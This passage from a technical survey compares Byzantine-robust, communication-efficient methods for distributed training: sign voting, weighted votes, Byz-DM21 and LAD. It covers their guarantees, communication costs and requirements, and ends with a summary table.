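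An attacker who changes its behaviour is harder to handle, because the server learns each worker's weight in each coordinate from the whole history of votes. Suppose an attacker agrees with the result in some coordinate 90% of the time for 1,000 rounds. Its weight there is then 2.2, nearly seven times that of an honest worker with a 42% error rate. If it votes against the result in each of the next 500 rounds, its estimated error rate rises only to 40%, so it still has more weight than the honest worker.

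### Sending more than one bit

A server can also drop the vote, collect more detailed messages and combine them with a rule such as the trimmed mean. Like clipping, this keeps some information about the size of each gradient. Recent methods also compress the messages, though less than a vote does.

#### Two running averages

Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, describe a method called Byz-DM21. In each round, every honest worker does the following:

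1. It updates a running average of its gradients, $v \leftarrow \beta v + (1-\beta)\tilde g$, as in Signum.
2. It averages that average again, $u \leftarrow \beta u + (1-\beta)v$.
3. It compares $u$ with $h$, the server's current estimate of $u$, and sends only the largest entries of the difference $u-h$.
4. Worker and server both add those entries to $h$.

The server then applies a robust rule to all the workers' $h$ vectors. Entries that a worker leaves out remain in the difference and grow until the worker sends them.

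The second averaging doubles the delay and, for small $1-\beta$, roughly halves the variance of the noise. A single average with β = 0.95 would have almost the same noise and delay as two with β = 0.9, so lower noise alone is not a reason to average twice. Li and colleagues do prove an advantage over an earlier method with one average, but it concerns compression, which amplifies a smaller noise term when there are two averages.

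The guarantee covers omniscient colluding attackers, provided they are a minority. It needs neither symmetric noise nor growing batches. The average squared length of the gradient is at most a sum of terms that vanish with longer training, plus

$$32\,\kappa\,G^2,$$

where $G^2$ again bounds the variance across honest clients' gradients, and κ is the same kind of factor as in the bound for the median, here for whichever rule the server uses. If all clients draw on the same data, $G$ is zero and training approaches a stationary point even with small batches. The vote without momentum cannot do that against the same attackers.

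When clients differ, the bound can be large. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) shows that no rule can have a κ below $B/(M-2B)$. With 20% attackers this minimum is 1/3, which makes the last term at least 10.7 times $G^2$. The paper also gives the first proof that Multi-Krum has a finite κ. With 20% attackers, the best version of Multi-Krum, which averages $M-B$ vectors, has a κ between 1.3 and 4.4, at least four times the minimum.

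None of this applies to the vote, because the vote has no finite κ when applied to gradients. If the honest gradients in some coordinate are all very close to 0.1, any rule with a finite κ must return a value close to 0.1, but the vote returns 1.

Byz-VR-DM21, a variant with variance reduction, also corrects the running average for the latest change in the model's parameters. Each worker computes the gradient of its new batch at both the current and the previous parameters and adds the difference to the old average. This takes two gradient computations per round, but halving the target gradient size multiplies the number of rounds by about 8, compared with 16 for Byz-DM21.

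Both versions need more communication than the vote. In the experiments, workers sent the largest 10% of entries. For a model with 1.66 million parameters, each entry sent needs 32 bits for its value and about 21 for its position, which averages 5.3 bits per model parameter. The server sends back the full model, at 32 bits per parameter.

The server also has to store a separate $h$ for every worker. For the same model, that is about 6.7 megabytes per worker, or 6.7 terabytes for a million phones. The algorithm also requires every worker to take part in every round, which phones cannot do.

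#### Gradient coding with a robust rule

*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) combines a robust rule with shared data in a method called LAD. Every device holds the whole dataset, which the server has divided into $M$ subsets. In each round, the server assigns $r$ random subsets to each device, and the device sends back the average of the gradients on those subsets.

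Messages from honest devices then differ less, which leaves attackers less room to hide. If $G^2$ is the variance of the gradients across subsets, the variance of an honest message is at most

$$\frac{M-r}{r(M-1)}\,G^2.$$

With 100 devices, this is 19% of $G^2$ when each device processes 5 subsets, and 9% when it processes 10. If every device processes every subset, both this and the error caused by attackers are zero. Unlike Election Coding's perfect version or DRACO, LAD lets the server choose any load in between. LAD also allows the attackers to be different devices in every round, a case in which momentum loses its advantage.

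A compressed version, Com-LAD, sends fewer bits, but the compression leaves an error even when every device processes all the data. Li and colleagues tested the uncompressed method on a linear regression with 100 devices, 20 of which sent −2 times their correct message. Adding LAD to the trimmed mean improved the result, and larger loads improved it further. Like Election Coding, the method does not suit federated learning, and the paper itself distinguishes its setting from federated learning.

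#### How the methods compare

The next table compares these methods with the plain vote. "Up" is what a worker sends per parameter in each round, and "down" is what the server sends back.

| Method | Proven protection | Bits up / down | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | Any minority of blind attackers; colluding ones only where $(1-\alpha)p > 1/2$ | 1 / 1 | Common data, symmetric noise with one peak, growing batches |
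| Election Coding, perfect version | Same result as a vote without attackers, for up to $B$ corrupted messages | 1 / 1 | Shared data, more than $2B+1$ partitions per worker on average |
| Vote with momentum | Outside the theorems for the vote | 1 / 1 | The same workers in most rounds |
| Credit-weighted vote | None; experiments only | 1 / 1 | Lasting identities, mostly correct early results |
| Park and Lee's weighted vote | Any minority that flips signs at a fixed rate | 1 / 1 | Lasting identities, stable behaviour |
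| Byz-DM21 | Any minority, with an error that grows with differences between clients | about 5 / 32 | All workers in every round, one stored vector per worker |
| LAD | Any minority, with an error that falls as the load rises | 32 / 32 | The whole dataset on every device |

The table compares guarantees, and the experiments give less evidence about which method works best in practice. Li, Liu and Yi tested Byz-DM21 with 8 attackers among 20 workers, under four attacks including the one from *A Little Is Enough*. On a simple classification task, it converged faster than three other compressed robust methods, none of which was the majority vote. The uncompressed tests of LAD did not include the vote either. These papers therefore don't measure how much accuracy the extra bits add over a vote with momentum against the same attackers.
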